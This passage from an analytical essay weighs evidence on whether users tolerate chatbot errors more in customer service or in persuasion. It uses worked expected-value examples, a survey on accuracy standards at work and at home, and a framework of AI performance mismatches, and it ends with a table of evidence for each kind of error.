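But these findings concern persuasive motives and don't show whether users tolerate errors less in persuasion. Suspicion makes even an accurate message less persuasive. For example, a notice revealing a political chatbot's instructions made it about half as persuasive. To support the claim about tolerance, researchers would have to show that an error does more damage when people are aware of a persuasive motive. The opposite is also possible, because a clumsy mistake may make a chatbot seem less like a skilled manipulator.

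Nor is suspicion confined to persuasion, since customers may also see a tactic in an error that benefits the shop.

### Why errors might do more harm in customer service

A customer often acts on an answer straight away and loses money if it is wrong, as Jake Moffatt did after buying full-price tickets on a chatbot's advice. Someone who donates $1 after hearing a false statistic loses at most $1, and might have donated it anyway.

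Customers are also more likely to discover an error. A customer who was wrongly promised a refund can see that it hasn't arrived, while a donor may never have a reason to check a statistic. In the political experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, but a researcher who measured only persuasion could mistake unnoticed errors for tolerated ones.

Customers don't always tolerate small errors either. Kim and colleagues found that people testing a booking system quit because it repeated itself, although they had no real bookings to lose.

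### Why staying is a poor measure of tolerance

A worked example shows how users' goals can determine who leaves, even if everyone dislikes errors equally. Suppose a customer is seeking a $50 refund and thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of getting it through the chat. Then the assistant contradicts itself, and she lowers her estimate to 40 per cent. Continuing will take $5 worth of effort. Her expected gain from continuing is

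before the error: 0.6 × $50 − $5 = $25

after the error: 0.4 × $50 − $5 = $15

The error has cost her $10 in expected value, but she stays because $15 is still better than nothing. She would leave only if her estimate fell below 10 per cent ($5/$50).

Now suppose a chatbot asks a different person for a donation. This person expects 50 cents' worth of interest or satisfaction from continuing the conversation, which would take 30 cents' worth of time. The chatbot then repeats a question, which causes 30 cents' worth of annoyance. The expected gain falls from 20 cents to minus 10 cents, so the person leaves. The error did far less harm than in the refund chat, but a researcher who measured tolerance by counting departures would conclude that people are less tolerant of errors in persuasion.

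Small changes to the situation reverse both decisions. If the shop also has a phone line that offers a 70 per cent chance of a refund for $12 of effort, calling is worth 0.7 × $50 − $12 = $23. The customer would prefer the chat before the error, when it is worth $25, but would prefer to call after the error, when the chat is worth $15. If the person asked to donate would lose a $2 payment by leaving, as participants in the Jessie experiment apparently would have, they would stay to the end and could still refuse to donate.

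The customer who stays after the contradiction does not necessarily trust the assistant. She thinks she will probably not get her refund, and she may save a copy of the chat, check the shop's terms or ask to speak to a person.

An error she misses has a different effect. Suppose the assistant wrongly says that she doesn't need a receipt, which reduces her real chance of a refund from 60 to 5 per cent. She still expects to gain $25, but continuing would now lose her $2.50 on average (0.05 × $50 − $5 = −$2.50). She stays because she trusts the assistant too much, but her behaviour looks the same as patience.

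### Accuracy at work and in personal life

Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed 300 English-speaking adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They collected the answers in September 2024 and published the results in February 2026. The main analysis covers 170 people who rated how important it was that AI tools gave accurate information, both for work and in their personal lives.

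| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24% | 9% |
| Very or extremely important | 67% | 33% |
| At least moderately important | 95% | 71% |

The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups of respondents can't explain the gap. Twenty-nine people said accuracy was extremely important at work but not in their personal lives, and three said the reverse.

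Besanson and Todeschini suggest that mistakes at work are more likely to damage someone's reputation or finances, and that people are more accountable for them. This fits the idea that higher stakes reduce tolerance. But the survey didn't measure stakes. Respondents said how important accuracy was, not which errors they would accept, and they had to decide for themselves what "accurate" meant.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. According to the paper, 14.0 per cent of respondents skipped the question about work and 14.3 per cent skipped the one about personal life. At most 28.3 per cent can therefore have skipped one or both, so at least 215 people should have answered both, rather than the 170 reported. The reported gap is large enough that it may well remain after a correction, but the exact percentages are less dependable.

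The survey's result can't show whether people tolerate errors more in customer service or in persuasion, because its two settings don't correspond to these kinds of conversation. Asking a shop for a refund and hearing a charity's appeal are both usually personal matters.

Some 34 per cent of respondents said that losing AI apps would significantly affect their personal lives, while 15 per cent said the same about losing AI tools at work. They reported more dependence in their personal lives, where they demanded less accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that people put up with errors from systems they need. But the question about personal life gave navigation apps as an example, and people may depend on those because they are usually accurate.

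People who relied more on AI at work were less likely to hold it to a stricter standard there than at home. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy users may be comfortable with occasional errors. But these users could just as well have high standards in both places.

### Stakes, checking, expectations and alternatives

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, examined 774 examples of AI systems, including 261 cases of harm, to work out when a system's likely performance falls short of what its task requires. The resulting framework is based on researchers' judgments rather than measurements of users' reactions, but it shows why the kind of task may be a poor guide to users' tolerance of errors.

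Two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrate the importance of stakes. Both use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. One helps staff decide whether to investigate a family after a report of mistreatment, so an error could separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. The other identifies families with newborns who might want support, so a false alarm only sends a family information it doesn't need. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the first system needs excellent performance, while moderate performance is enough for the second.

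The stakes vary as much within customer service and within persuasion as they do between the two. A wrong closing time is less serious than a wrong refund deadline, and a false figure in a charity appeal is usually less serious than a false claim about a vaccine.

An error causes less trouble if the user can find and fix it quickly. A listener can immediately skip an unwanted song on Spotify, but a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a motion has to verify every citation, which can take as much time as the draft saved. For the same reason, a customer may forgive a wrong date in a booking summary more readily than a false rule hidden in the shop's terms.

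Expecting errors does not always make people more tolerant of them. Saxena and colleagues note that people expect errors from creative tools and may even find them useful, but people who use AI to detect financial fraud also expect errors and still need to catch them. Someone who expects a chatbot to invent facts may therefore be less surprised when it does, but no more willing to lose a refund because of it.

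Better alternatives should make customers less tolerant of errors, as the phone line did in the refund example. None of these studies varied the alternatives, so the size of this effect in real conversations is unknown.

### Evidence for each error and task

The table separates measured reactions from those that can only be inferred from related evidence or individual cases. No error has a measured reaction in both columns, so the evidence does not show whether users tolerate errors more in customer service or in persuasion.

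| Error | Customer service | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | **Measured, weakly.** Some people testing a booking system quit in annoyance, but Kim and colleagues did not test a version without repetition. | **Inferred.** It may irritate people or wear down their resistance. Filtering out some repetition and contradiction did not significantly raise donations, and no study varied repetition alone. |
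| Contradiction | **Inferred.** Customers probably stay to sort out a conflicting date or charge if the request matters to them, but trust the assistant less. | **Inferred.** It may suggest carelessness or dishonesty. Donation chatbots that users rated as more consistent did not reliably raise more money. |
| Invented fact | **Inferred from individual cases.** Customers act on it if they don't notice, and may complain, claim compensation or cancel when they find out. | **Measured, but not for donations.** False political claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In a quiz, people followed an AI less often after seeing through one of its false arguments. |
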